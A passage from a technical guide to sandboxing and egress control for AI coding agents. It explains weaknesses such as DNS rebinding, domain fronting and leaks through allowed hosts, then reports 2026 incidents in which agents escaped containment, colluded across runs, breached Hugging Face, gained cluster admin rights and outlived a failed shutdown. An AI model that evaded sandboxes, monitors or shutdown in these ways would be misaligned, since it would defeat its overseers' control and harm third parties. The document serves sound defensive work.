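| Decrypting proxy | The whole request and reply | The meaning of data that the program encrypted or disguised beforehand | Sites where some requests are acceptable and others are not |

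Hostname rules differ between tools, so operators can misread them. In Codex, `*.example.com` covers the subdomains of example.com but not example.com itself, and a deny rule always overrides an allow rule. The experimental filtering proxy for Docker's agent sandboxes, described in Docker's *Network policies*, treats the wildcard the same way but applies the most specific rule. If an operator denies `*.example.com` and allows api.example.com, Docker's proxy permits connections to api.example.com and Codex's blocks them. Docker also names its two modes the opposite way from most of the field. Its "allowlist mode", the default for new sandboxes, permits everything except listed destinations, and its "denylist mode" blocks everything except listed destinations.

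Codex is also easy to misconfigure because it has separate switches for network access and the proxy. If access is on and the proxy is off, commands can connect to anything. Turning the proxy on while access is off has no effect.

### Codex on Windows: from advisory to enforced

OpenAI's Windows sandbox for Codex shows why the scope of a network rule matters. In September 2025, Codex users on Windows could either approve nearly every command or let the agent run everything without restrictions. Codex could use Seatbelt on macOS and seccomp and bubblewrap on Linux, but Windows had no ready equivalent.

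The team rejected three Windows mechanisms. AppContainer, the native sandbox for apps, suits programs whose needs are known in advance, whereas a coding agent may run a shell, Git, Python or almost any other tool. Windows Sandbox provides a disposable virtual machine, but Codex has to work on the user's actual files and tools, and home editions of Windows do not include it. Integrity levels, which stop less trusted processes from changing more trusted files, would have let every low-trust process on the machine write to the user's project folder.

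The first prototype ran without administrator rights. It limited where commands could write by creating a Windows identity that belonged to no real user and giving it write access to the project folder. Restricting network access was harder, because adding Windows Firewall rules generally requires administrator rights.

The prototype therefore changed the environment that commands started in. It set variables that pointed to a dead proxy address and another that made Git's connections over SSH, a remote login protocol, fail immediately. It also put stubs for SSH and the file-copying tool SCP ahead of the real programs in the list of folders that Windows searches. Git commands and package installers would then fail, and the agent would have to ask the user for access.

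This stopped much ordinary traffic, but Wiesen judged it "only advisory" because a program could find the real tool another way or open a socket itself. Even harmless programs with their own networking code would have bypassed it unintentionally.

The team wanted firewall rules instead, but found no rule that covered the agent's commands and nothing else:

| Basis for the rule | Why it did not fit |
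|---|---|
| The sandbox's artificial identity | Windows Firewall cannot match this kind of identity |
| The Codex program | The rule would not cover Git, Python or other programs that Codex starts |
| The Python program | The rule would block Python for the user's other work too |
| The ordinary user | The agent's commands ran as the real user, so the rule would cut off everything that person ran |
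| A port or address | The aim was to block all outbound access for one process tree, not to close port 443 for the whole machine |

The team then accepted that setup would need an administrator's approval. The redesigned sandbox creates two local accounts, CodexSandboxOffline and CodexSandboxOnline, and adds firewall rules that block all outbound traffic from the first. Commands that must stay offline run under that account, so the firewall now blocks a Python script that opens its own socket, just as it blocks a package installer.

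Windows users normally cannot read one another's profile folders, so the setup program has to grant the separate sandbox accounts read access to the real user's files. It does part of this in the background because changing the permissions can be slow. It also encrypts the accounts' passwords and stores them where sandboxed commands cannot read them. Codex could not reliably start a restricted process under another account, so a small program called the command runner starts under the sandbox account first and then launches the command with reduced rights.

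InfoQ's *How OpenAI Built a Secure Windows Sandbox for Codex Agents* covered the design in June 2026. Wiesen's account includes no measurements of attacks against it, but the design is an improvement because the kernel applies the firewall rule whether or not the program cooperates. OpenAI's documentation still lists both `unelevated` and `elevated` as valid Windows sandbox settings, so administrators should check which one their machines use.

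These firewall rules can only turn off network access for an account. Allowing a few sites and blocking the rest requires a proxy, plus rules that stop traffic from bypassing it.

### A default-deny design

A default-deny design blocks everything the operator has not permitted. Winninger (2026) publishes such a configuration for one developer's laptop in *Steerability via constraints*. The agent normally runs in a virtual machine, but when it needs the graphics processor it runs in a container, which Winninger treats as a weaker boundary. In both cases, the agent can reach the internet only through one proxy.

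| Where the rule applies | Permitted | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop's firewall, traffic from the virtual machine | Requesting a network address (DHCP), connecting to the proxy, and ICMP, the protocol behind ping | Everything else, including DNS lookups and direct connections |
| Laptop's firewall, traffic from the container's account | Connecting to the proxy | Everything else |
| Proxy | Tunnels to port 443 on listed sites | All other sites and ports |

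The proxy's allowlist includes PyPI, GitHub, the model-sharing site Hugging Face, a few software mirrors and several companies' model services. The virtual machine doesn't need to look up outside domain names because the proxy does that for the sites it permits. This closes the DNS route for leaking data without breaking permitted connections.

Winninger turns off the virtual machine's firewall and does all the filtering on the laptop, because code that gained administrator rights inside the virtual machine could change a firewall there but not the one on the laptop. The container's rules likewise apply to an account number that the laptop's kernel assigns, so they still apply whatever the agent does inside its own namespace. *Permission Denied* ties its firewall rule to a dedicated account for the same purpose.

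A separate, permanent set of rules drops traffic from the agent's account to private address ranges, which home and office networks use for internal machines, and to link-local addresses, which work only on the local network segment. Cloud providers use one link-local address for the metadata service that hands out a machine's credentials. Docker blocks the same ranges by default, along with their equivalents in IPv6, the newer address format. An operator who blocks only the IPv4 ranges may leave an internal service reachable over IPv6.

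The proxy's address lies in one of the private ranges, so Winninger had to add an exception for it. Exceptions like this need testing because, as Winninger notes, if one group of rules in the Linux firewall nftables accepts a packet and another rejects it, the packet is rejected. A rule that permits the proxy may therefore have no effect, depending on where the rule is added.

Even if firewall rules block the sandbox from internal addresses, code inside it may still reach them through the proxy, which connects under its own account and is not subject to those rules. A permitted hostname might point to an internal address, by accident or because someone changed its DNS record. Codex's proxy looks up the name first and refuses the connection if the result is a private address, even when the name is on the permitted list. Docker's proxy skips its address check for hosts the operator has explicitly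 permitted, which Docker says improves performance.

OpenAI describes Codex's check as best-effort. An attacker can bypass it with DNS rebinding, where a name resolves to a public address when the proxy checks it and to a private one when the proxy connects. Preventing this completely would require the proxy to connect to the exact address it checked. For anyone who expects to face hostile DNS servers, OpenAI advises also enforcing egress rules at a lower layer. A firewall that stops the proxy from contacting internal machines would do this.

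Enforcing network controls breaks some programs. A program that ignored the proxy variables could bypass the first Windows prototype's network controls, but it fails under an enforced design. In *Codex internet access not working*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, a developer reported that tests could not reach an outside service from Codex's cloud even with internet access on. Another user replied that the tests had to use the proxy variable. Docker's sandbox also blocks protocols other than HTTP and HTTPS, so the hospital's database driver would not work there. Operators should expect some failures like these and avoid fixing them by opening the network.

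### OpenAI's own policy and its logs

In May 2026, OpenAI published parts of the network policy it applies to its own staff's use of Codex. The policy permits expected destinations, blocks some known ones, and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. In the published excerpt, it permits Microsoft's login site and OpenAI's own subdomains, and blocks pastebin.com, where anyone can post text. It also restricts the web tool to pages OpenAI has cached.

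Explicitly blocking a site is useful even in a policy that already stops unfamiliar ones, because a user or reviewer can approve an unfamiliar site during a session but not a blocked one. The reviewer can be a model, such as the Auto-review model OpenAI uses for requests that cross the sandbox's boundary, which can include requests to reach a new site.

The excerpt also turns on `allow_local_binding`, with a comment that this lets Codex interact with the user's own machine, where developers often run test servers. According to OpenAI's documentation, the setting opens wider access to local and private networks, and a rule for one exact local address is enough when a command needs a single service. The hospital should prefer the narrow rule because the analyst's computer can contact many internal systems.

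Administrators can stop individual users from widening the list of allowed domains. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* includes an option to accept only centrally managed domains, and Claude Code has a similar one. Without that option, Claude Code asks the user about each new domain, and according to Anthropic, permission for a host can also cover later connections. A user who approves sites out of habit can gradually build a very broad list.

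The list can also be widened based on the text of a command. The README of OpenAI's proxy, reproduced in docs.rs' *zerobox-network-proxy 0.3.3*, describes a hook that lets the surrounding program approve a connection because the user has already approved the command that makes it. Explicitly denied sites and local addresses stay blocked. If a harness used this hook with a broad approval for Python, the network policy would inherit the weakness of the command filter.

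The proxy can log each decision. According to the README, an entry includes the time, the host and port, the request method, the decision (allowed, denied or queried) and the reason. It can also include the user's account and a conversation identifier, so security staff can match a connection to the prompt and tool call behind it. The proxy leaves out the full web address because it could contain private data, so the log can show that a script contacted GitHub but not which project it opened.

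Other products report blocked requests more directly. GitHub adds a warning to the proposed code change when the firewall blocks a request from its Copilot cloud agent. Docker lists each host with the rule that matched, the number of requests and the time of the latest one. The hospital could run the billing job a few times with harmless test data and use such a list to write its policy. However, a tampered package might contact the attacker's server only when the job processes real data.

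Codex does not export its proxy's records by default. If network access is off, its command-line version cannot send logs to a central server until the operator opens a route for them.

### What a list of hostnames leaves open

The most common weakness of a hostname list is that a permitted site may accept uploads. An agent that fixes software may need to download from GitHub, where anyone can open an account and store data. Anthropic and Docker warn that permitting a broad domain such as github.com can let data out. Without decrypting the traffic, a proxy cannot distinguish a download of the hospital's own code from an upload of patient records to a stranger's project.

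Wildcard rules increase the risk because many hosting companies give each customer a subdomain. A rule that allows all of a company's subdomains may permit thousands of sites controlled by different people. Operators can reduce the risk by listing exact hosts and checking who else can write to each one.

Limiting requests to read-only HTTP methods only partly prevents data from leaving the sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, users of Codex's cloud can restrict requests to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, which normally fetch information. This stops ordinary uploads, but a program can still put data in the URL it requests, and the receiving server can record it. The restriction is most useful when combined with a short list of trusted hosts.

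The README for OpenAI's proxy also contradicts itself about read-only mode. One passage says the proxy blocks encrypted tunnels in this mode unless it can decrypt them, and another says the limit on HTTP methods does not apply to HTTPS. Nearly all web traffic is encrypted, so an operator who depends on this mode should test it.

An allowlist of domain names also does not guarantee which site a program reaches. In domain fronting, a program connects using a permitted name and then, inside the encrypted connection, requests a different site served by the same hosting company. Whether this works depends on how the hosting company handles mismatched names. Anthropic states that its built-in proxy could miss domain fronting because the proxy relies on the name the program supplies. It recommends a decrypting proxy to anyone who needs a stronger guarantee.

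The proxy has to accept input from untrusted code, and it can crash, misread a request or apply the wrong rule. A package proxy failed in July 2026. Winninger runs the proxy in a container with a read-only file system and almost no special privileges, to limit what an attacker could gain by taking control of it. Codex's proxy accepts connections only from the same machine unless the operator changes a setting whose name begins with "dangerously". If the proxy stops working, the firewall should leave the sandbox offline instead of restoring a direct route.

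### Whether to decrypt

Decryption lets an operator write much narrower rules. A decrypting proxy can permit downloads from one GitHub project while refusing uploads and every other project, and it can check that the request inside the connection is for the site the tunnel was opened to. According to Winninger, NVIDIA's OpenShell, a sandbox for coding agents, applies rules by HTTP method and path in this way. Some proxies also add passwords or keys to decrypted requests, so the sandbox never holds them. Willison's external sandboxes have an optional proxy that does this.

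The proxy can decrypt traffic without causing errors only if it presents its own certificate for each site and programs in the sandbox trust the authority that signed it. Anyone who obtains that authority's private key can impersonate any website to those programs. OpenShell limits the risk by creating a temporary authority for the sandbox. If an operator instead installed one permanent authority on every computer in the hospital, a single stolen key could expose all the staff's web traffic.

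Some programs reject the new certificate authority. An application may accept only one particular certificate, a practice called pinning, and some Python packages do not use the operating system's list of trusted authorities. The requests package, for example, has traditionally used a separate list, which an operator may have to configure. Docker offers a bypass mode for hosts that cannot work with decryption. In this mode, the proxy still checks host names and ports but can no longer inspect the content, and Docker advises against using it for broad domains.

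Decryption also reduces privacy, because the proxy handles every password, access token and document that passes through it in readable form. At the hospital, this could include patient data, so the proxy and its logs would need the same protection as patient records. Winninger avoids decryption in the network proxy partly to keep the proxy from reading the content, and accepts coarser rules as a result. A separate proxy reads only the traffic between the agent and its model, and a small language model checks that traffic for prompt injections. Winninger calls this component a proof of concept.

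A proxy can decrypt traffic without inspecting the data. Docker's proxy decrypts HTTPS connections by default to enforce its policies and add credentials, but Docker says its filtering does not inspect the content. Even a proxy that searches for patient names would miss them in a file that the script had compressed or encrypted before sending.

Decrypting traffic therefore seems worthwhile mainly when an agent needs a site where anyone can upload content and the operator can specify which requests to allow. If the agent needs only a few hosts that accept no uploads, an allowlist of hostnames is simpler and adds less risk. If the job needs no outside sites, turning off the network is better than either.

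### Installing packages

Package installation is often the main reason an agent needs the internet, and vendors provide ready-made lists of allowed domains for it. Codex's cloud has a preset called "Common dependencies", which held 71 domains when Willison described it in 2025. GitHub's Copilot agent has a recommended list that is on by default. These lists save work, but an operator who uses one is trusting every site on it, and a Python job may need only two or three.

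A shorter list can block hosts that the agent needs and still permit uploads. Docker's documentation gives a five-entry example that permits only package sources. Under Docker's matching rules, the example's wildcard for PyPI does not cover pypi.org itself, which pip contacts by default. The list also blocks the service that runs the agent's model, as Docker points out, so an agent inside the sandbox would stop working until the operator added that host. It does include github.com, which has the upload problem described above.

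If the sandbox can reach PyPI directly, the installer can fetch any package on it. Anyone with an account can publish there, so the agent might install a harmful package with a plausible name, and code in the sandbox could in principle publish data to the registry.

An internal mirror, a server run by the organisation that holds copies of packages, avoids much of this. Staff choose the packages and versions, the mirror downloads them from PyPI, and the sandbox can fetch them only from the mirror. The mirror should refuse uploads from the sandbox. Configuring the installer to use the mirror is not enough, because a script can name another source, so the firewall also has to block the sandbox's access to PyPI.

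OpenAI uses a related arrangement for ChatGPT's code tool. Willison (2026) reported in January, in *What we learned today about this ChatGPT “container” environment*, that Python code there could not make general internet requests, but installers could fetch packages through curated internal proxies. A separate tool could download files from some public addresses. Such a system lets users add a library during a task without giving their scripts open internet access.

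A package mirror's protection depends on how it gets its packages. If it fetches any package on request, the sandbox no longer connects to PyPI directly, but the agent can still download a harmful package. If staff approve each version, they may notice a suspicious one, and even a delay of a few days gives other people time to report a harmful release. But staff then have to review updates promptly, including security fixes, and agents will sometimes fail because a package is missing. The mirror also connects to both the sandbox and the internet, so a flaw in it could open a route between them.

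Codex's cloud installs packages before the agent starts, so it doesn't need to run a mirror. A harmful package could still run code during setup, when the network is on and configured secrets are available. The agent also cannot install a library it later needs unless the user permits internet access.

The hospital's monthly job can run without network access because it is predictable, and its virtual machine can be loaded beforehand with the packages and billing records the script needs. If the analyst later wanted the agent to try different statistical packages, the hospital could add a firewall rule that allows connections to a read-only package mirror at one address and port.

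## Why isolation and egress control are separate layers

Suppose nobody has preloaded the billing job's data and packages, so the script has to query the hospital's database, using a password in an environment variable, and fetch one package from a read-only mirror. Suppose also that hidden instructions in the laboratory's spreadsheet have led the agent to write a harmful script. The damage then depends on which of the two controls the hospital has.

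### Four versions of the same run

With neither control, the script runs on the analyst's computer with the analyst's permissions and an open network connection. It can read the password and the old patient exports, and send both to any address. It can also change or delete any file that the analyst can.

With isolation only, the script runs in a new virtual machine that has an open network connection. The script cannot read the patient exports, and it cannot alter the analyst's computer unless the hypervisor has a flaw. But the job needs the password, so the password is inside the virtual machine, and the script can send it to a stranger. The stranger may be unable to use it if the database accepts connections only from inside the hospital, but the script runs there, so it can query the database and send out the results. It can also contact the appointments server and other internal machines.

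With egress control only, the script runs on the analyst's computer again, but the kernel lets its process tree contact only the database and the package mirror. The script can read the password and the exports but cannot send them directly to any other address. However, it can change the analyst's files, including any that the network control depends on. If the analyst's account can edit the list of permitted addresses, so can the script. If the rule covers only the script's process tree, the script can leave a command in a settings file that later runs outside that tree, with the analyst's normal network access. Anthropic combines the two controls in Claude Code for this reason, saying that without file isolation, a compromised agent "could easily escape the sandbox and gain network access". A filter on separate network equipment would survive such tampering, but it would apply to the whole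 computer, so it would have to permit every site the analyst's other work requires.

With both controls, the script runs in the virtual machine, and a firewall on the host allows connections only to the database and the mirror. The script can still read the password, but it cannot send the password directly to any other server or alter the analyst's computer.

| Controls | Can the script read the password? | Can the password leave? | Can the script alter the host? | What else remains possible |
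|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Yes | Yes, to any address | Yes, wherever the analyst can write | Theft of the patient exports; attacks on internal machines |
| Isolation only | Yes, because the job needs it | Yes, to any address | No, unless the hypervisor has a flaw | Theft of database records; attacks on internal machines |
| Egress control only | Yes | Not directly, but possibly after tampering | Yes, wherever the analyst can write | Deleting or changing the analyst's files; weakening the network control |
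| Both | Yes, because the job needs it | Only through permitted services or the script's output | No, unless the hypervisor has a flaw | Misuse of the database; damage in the workspace; harmful output files |

The script can read the password in every row, so adding the second control does not protect all data equally. To send the patient exports to a stranger, the script would have to escape the virtual machine and get past the firewall. The password is already inside the virtual machine, so only the firewall protects it, and one mistake in the firewall's rules could be enough to expose it.

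Products often apply one of the controls only in part. Codex enforces both file and network limits on macOS, Linux and Windows, according to *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026). OpenAI explains that by default, Codex can read files almost anywhere on the computer but can write only in the workspace and has no internet access. A user who turns on unrestricted network access to install a package therefore removes the main protection for every file Codex can read.

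### What both controls still allow

A script can misuse any service it is allowed to contact. For instance, it has all the rights of the database account it uses, so it can falsify records if that account can change them. After files left Claude Cowork through Anthropic's own permitted service, Anthropic concluded that an allowlist works more like a grant of every function the listed destinations offer than like a filter on destinations.

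Data can also leave in the agent's replies. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* (July 2026) describes attacks the company's security team staged against agents connected to chat systems. Egress control stopped the team from sending credentials out over the network, but the team could often get the agent to reveal them in the chat. At the hospital, whatever the script prints goes back to the model, which may run on another company's servers.

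Inside the workspace, the script can delete or corrupt files. It could also write a false report, which might do the most harm because the hospital could pay inflated bills for months without noticing. Claude Cowork lets users share a folder as read-only, writable, or writable without permission to delete. The hospital could similarly share the laboratory's spreadsheet as read-only and give the script a separate, empty folder for its report.

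The script can also cause harm outside the sandbox without escaping it, by writing a file that a trusted program later acts on. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reported in July 2026 that the company Pillar Security had found such problems in four widely used coding agents.

### Reducing the remaining harm

If a credential stays outside the sandbox, a proxy can add it to the requests that need it. Willison describes how Deno Sandbox, a hosted service for running untrusted code, does this. The developer specifies each secret and the host it is meant for. Inside the sandbox, the environment variable contains a placeholder instead of the secret. The proxy substitutes the real secret only when a program sends a request to that host, so a stolen placeholder is useless anywhere else.

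Code in the sandbox can still misuse the service through the proxy while the job is running, so the proxy also needs to check requests. In the web version of Claude Code, Git logs in to a proxy with a limited credential. Anthropic says the proxy checks the credential and the contents of the request, for example that it changes only the agreed branch, before attaching the real token and forwarding the request to GitHub. A harmful script could still put bad code on that branch, but it could not use the token on the user's other projects.

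A proxy can also reject credentials that do not belong to the job. Hidden instructions may include an attacker's key and tell the agent to upload data to the attacker's account on a permitted service. Anthropic now prevents this in Cowork with a proxy that passes requests to Anthropic's service only if they carry the virtual machine's own session token.

These proxies do not work with most database drivers. To keep the database password out of the sandbox, the hospital could supply the month's billing records through a small service, much like the function staff would write for Monty.

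Some jobs require giving the code a credential. NVIDIA considers an environment variable a reasonable place for it when a container runs only the operator's own code, but an unsafe one when an agent can run commands there. It recommends short-lived tokens with narrow rights, which the operator revokes as soon as the task ends. A short lifetime limits how long a stolen token works, but a script may need only seconds to copy a table. Narrow rights limit what the script can copy. The hospital would therefore gain more from a database account restricted to one month's billing records than from a general password that changes every night.

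Output files need checking before any other program uses them. NVIDIA advises operators never to share a writable folder with a sandbox if something outside the sandbox later executes files from it. According to OpenAI, Codex keeps its own configuration folder and the workspace's `.git` and `.agents` folders read-only. But this denylist protects only those folders, and other programs on the computer may read settings from other files in the workspace. NVIDIA also points out that a harmful setting added to a shared Git project may affect everyone who downloads the project.

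The hospital's report needs only a few columns of text and numbers. A program that staff maintain could check the format and reject anything unexpected, such as spreadsheet formulas, before the analyst opens the file. It could not verify the figures, so someone would still have to compare a sample with the original bills.

*Sandlock* can hold a program's file changes separately until the operator decides whether to apply, discard or inspect them. It cannot do this for network requests, which take effect immediately. *Sandlock* suggests a future version that would hold back outgoing web requests until the operator accepts the program's work.

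Discarding the environment after each task limits how long any damage lasts. NVIDIA warns that long-running sandboxes collect scripts, cached credentials and private data from earlier work, all of which an attacker could use. It recommends either creating a new sandbox for each task or rebuilding the sandbox regularly, such as once a week. For a monthly billing job, creating a new virtual machine each time adds little cost.

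However, anything the script wrote to shared storage or an outside service survives. For instance, hidden instructions in an agent's memory files load again whenever the agent starts. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison, describes agents in separate sandboxes that changed one another's behavior by leaving instructions in a shared package cache. Sandboxes that share a cache should therefore not be able to write to it.

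### Dividing a task into stages

A sandbox can give a script rights that are each legitimate but dangerous in combination. *Sandlock* uses Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. The billing job has all three because it fetches patients' billing records over the network and compares them with a file from another company.

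*Sandlock* lets a developer divide such a job into stages, each a separate process tree with its own rules for files, network access and resources. The stages pass data through pipes, the kernel's one-way channels. The stage that reads untrusted content has no network access, and the stage with network access never receives that content.

At the hospital, the first stage would have the password and a connection to the database, but no access to the spreadsheet. It would fetch the month's billing records and write them to a pipe. The second stage would have no password and no network access. It would read the records from the pipe, open the spreadsheet and list the discrepancies. Harmful code in the second stage could falsify the list or hide data in it, but could not query the database or connect to an outside server.

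This protection fails if the spreadsheet can influence the first stage's code. An agent that has already read the laboratory's cells might write a first stage that fetches far more than one month's bills. Either staff or a separate model that never receives the spreadsheet's text should therefore write that stage. *Sandlock* acknowledges that a compromised stage can still manipulate the data it passes on, and that the software enforces the developer's division without checking whether it is sensible.

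The kernel enforces fixed rules, such as which folders a stage may read, through Landlock and seccomp. A supervisor process outside the sandbox handles decisions that depend on what a program is doing. When a stage tries to connect to a host, the kernel pauses the system call and notifies the supervisor. The supervisor copies the address, checks the copy against the allowlist and uses that same copy to make the connection, so the program cannot substitute another address after the check.

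*Sandlock* also looks up each permitted hostname once, when the sandbox starts, and uses the same addresses throughout. This prevents DNS rebinding, which Codex's proxy can only make less likely, but the approach does not support wildcard hostnames. The supervisor can tighten the rules during a run, for example by removing network access when installation finishes and the tests begin. *Sandlock* will not run on kernels without the Landlock features it requires, which arrived in Linux 6.12.

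Its developers tested ten actions that the rules should either allow or stop, covering reading and writing files, connecting to hosts, accessing another stage's private folder, and exceeding or staying within limits on memory and process count. All ten had the expected result. These tests confirm that the rules work in ordinary use, but they did not include a determined attempt to break the sandbox.

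The supervisor slows network traffic slightly. When both ends of a connection ran in *Sandlock*, the median round trip for a 256-byte message rose from 20 to 55 microseconds, and the 99th percentile rose from 33 to 114. Docker's median was 19 microseconds. The developers consider the delay unimportant for agents, whose calls to a model take between 100 milliseconds and 10 seconds. If a policy restricts TCP connections only by port, the kernel enforces it without the supervisor, so there is no extra delay per call.

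### Whether the layers are independent

Two controls are most useful when no single failure disables both. Let *c* be the probability that one event disables both controls during a run. If there is no such event, let *a* and *b* be the probabilities that isolation and egress control fail, independently of each other. The probability that both fail is then

*P* = *c* + (1 − *c*)*ab*

Suppose, for illustration, that isolation and egress control each fail independently in 1% of runs. If nothing can defeat both at once, they both fail in one run out of 10,000. If a shared cause defeats both in 0.5% of runs, they both fail in about one run out of 200. The shared cause then accounts for almost all of the risk that both fail, so improving either control separately would barely reduce it.

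If bubblewrap confines a script and the firewall runs on the same machine, both depend on one kernel, and a single flaw in it could let the script defeat both. NVIDIA recommends virtualisation for this reason, and says the overhead is often modest compared with the time an agent spends waiting for its model. The stages in *Sandlock* have the same weakness because they all depend on one kernel, and its threat model excludes kernel flaws.

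Running the code in a virtual machine, with the firewall on the host, avoids this weakness, but a flaw in the hypervisor could give the code control of the host, including its firewall. Filtering traffic on separate network equipment would prevent that flaw from defeating both isolation and egress control.

Even within one product, a filter's location can affect whether code can tamper with it. Anthropic put the proxy that checks Cowork's session tokens inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from those of other customers' programs. Code that gained administrator rights there might be able to tamper with the proxy.

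One setting or decision can also remove both layers. OpenAI states that Codex's `danger-full-access` mode turns off the file and network limits together. It suggests this mode for containers that already provide isolation, but warns that a malicious project could then send out anything in the container, including Codex's credentials. Anthropic acknowledges that in Claude Code, a persuasive prompt injection or a tired user's approval can get a command run outside the sandbox, where neither limit applies. The first version of Cowork had no component that could grant such an exception.

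The table applies this test to several possible failures. It assumes that the firewall is on the host unless the first column says otherwise.

| Failure | Isolation | Egress control |
|---|---|---|
| A kernel flaw, with the script in an ordinary container | Fails | Fails |
| Code gains administrator rights inside a virtual machine | Holds | Holds |
| A hypervisor flaw gives code control of the host | Fails | Fails |
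| The same flaw, with the firewall on separate equipment | Fails | Holds |
| A mistake in the list of permitted addresses | Holds | Fails |
| The harness runs a command outside a sandbox that supplied both limits | Fails | Fails |
| Someone steals an administrator password that works for both controls | Fails | Fails |

The hospital could deal with the last row by having different people manage the virtual machine and the firewall, with separate accounts.

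Isolation can also interfere with monitoring. Companies often install security software that watches the programs on each computer, but this software cannot monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but admits that this is not live monitoring. The hospital would need to collect logs from inside its own virtual machine and send them somewhere the script could not alter them.

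An operator can look for shared causes of failure by turning off one control at a time, using harmless test data. If a test script runs outside the sandbox, the firewall should still block its connection to an unlisted address. If the operator opens the firewall, a script in the sandbox should still be unable to read a dummy patient export on the host. Codex has a command that runs any program in its sandbox and, on macOS, can log each refused action, so part of this test is easy to repeat after an update.

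## What incidents and tests show

In 2026, agents at several AI companies got past limits meant to contain them. The best-documented cases happened in tests of models' hacking ability, an unusual use of agents. But the limits that failed included containers, package mirrors and network filters, which ordinary operators also use.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. To measure the models' full ability, it had turned off several safeguards that its products use, such as classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity work. A research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release was responsible for much of what followed, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

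Each run had its own container with a shell, Python and a package installer. The containers had no direct internet access and got their packages through an internal mirror running JFrog's Artifactory. On 8 July, agents began to reach the internet through a previously unknown flaw in the mirror.

The agents were looking for answers to the test and inferred that Hugging Face might have them. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems, accessed credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI reports that its own customers' data was not affected.

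The separation between runs had also failed. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The messages passed through the package service, which the runs shared. Seven hundred of the agents later took part in the attack.

Host isolation failed later. The cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) writes in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* that OpenAI rebuilt the package server in early July without fixing a Linux kernel flaw that had been public for weeks. By 19 July, agents had administrator rights on one of OpenAI's research clusters.

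OpenAI staff missed chances to stop the agents. Green writes that an internal team saw an agent posting messages in late May and did nothing, and that OpenAI acted only in early July, when the agents' traffic crashed the server. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. An alert on 19 July, 11 days after the agents had reached the internet, led OpenAI to connect them to the intrusion the next day.

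The agents took control of a customer's application on Modal, one of the hosted sandbox services that smolagents supports, but Modal says its platform and the isolation between its customers were not compromised.

Much of this account depends on OpenAI. METR investigated with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Redwood says the published findings leave out some information it considered important, because the parties could not agree on how to describe it. The investigators did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication and did not check its claims.

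The rule against direct internet access did not protect OpenAI because the agents could reach a package mirror that had access. Files also left Anthropic's Claude Cowork through a permitted service, although that service was working as designed, while OpenAI's mirror had a flaw. Both services were part of the boundary, so an operator who adds a package mirror has to patch it, monitor it and limit its connections as strictly as those of the sandbox.

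In its first repairs, OpenAI removed Artifactory from the research environment, required every workload there to run in a small virtual machine, and at first denied all outbound connections. It rebuilt the compromised cluster and worked with JFrog to check the patches. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research prototype.

### Incidents at other layers

Also in July, OpenAI described an internal model for long tasks that got around its sandbox's limits and published a result on GitHub. The model took about an hour to find a vulnerability in the sandbox. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task, so the sandbox had seemed adequate without being tested much. OpenAI paused the model, added monitoring that can halt a session, and later returned it to limited internal use.

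In August, a model in one of OpenAI's coding evaluations wrote its own network code after its proxy failed.

On 20 September, a model in training reached an outside chatbot through a gap in the DNS filtering. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the model's shutdown mechanism also failed. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models for 11 days.

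In October, a flaw came to light in the network filtering of the cloud company Vercel.

Other laboratories found that their models had reached real systems during security tests. *OpenAI开始断网训练最强模型* (程, 2026), a report for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, states that Anthropic reviewed its past evaluations after OpenAI's disclosure and found three cases in which Claude had entered outside organisations' systems. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 got into a live website, read information and changed a database. SecurityWeek also reports that Anthropic and Meta had such incidents.

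In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, the agents had open internet access from the start. 程 reports 19 unauthorised online actions in ten runs by models from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol carried out two unsanctioned actions. The agents had no explicit instructions on how they could use the internet, and the institute considers this a possible contributing cause. Clearer instructions might have helped, but they would have been only advisory.

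### What OpenAI changed

In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced stricter requirements for research and a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the company's latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. OpenAI's largest planned training run remained on hold. More changes followed the September failure.

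| Part of the research environment | In the July evaluations | Later requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Running code | A container for each run | A virtual machine for high-risk or untrusted code |
| Network limits | No direct access, but indirect access through a shared service | Separate controls around the sandbox and around the whole cluster |
| Supporting services | A package server that many runs shared | Services isolated, restricted or replaced |
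| Monitoring of models' reasoning and actions | Mainly internal coding agents and the largest training runs | All reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Response to a serious alert | Staff could decide to let a run continue | Staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false |

The last row covers a failure that no sandbox could have prevented, since people had seen warning signs for weeks. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the monitoring after it knew what had happened. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it covers.

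OpenAI also moved its frontier training offline. Models still need practice in searching and browsing, so they search a large collection of web pages that the company saved in advance. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, it stops the job automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

OpenAI built a central system for stopping jobs by hand and connected it to every research workload that runs a model. OpenAI's *Control Room* states that the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also stops if the control system goes down, so a failure there no longer leaves the model running. Data can still leave before the halt, so the network controls remain necessary.

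Even this environment is not completely isolated. 程 reports that OpenAI considers full physical isolation infeasible for now because the training systems need outside services to run and monitor experiments.

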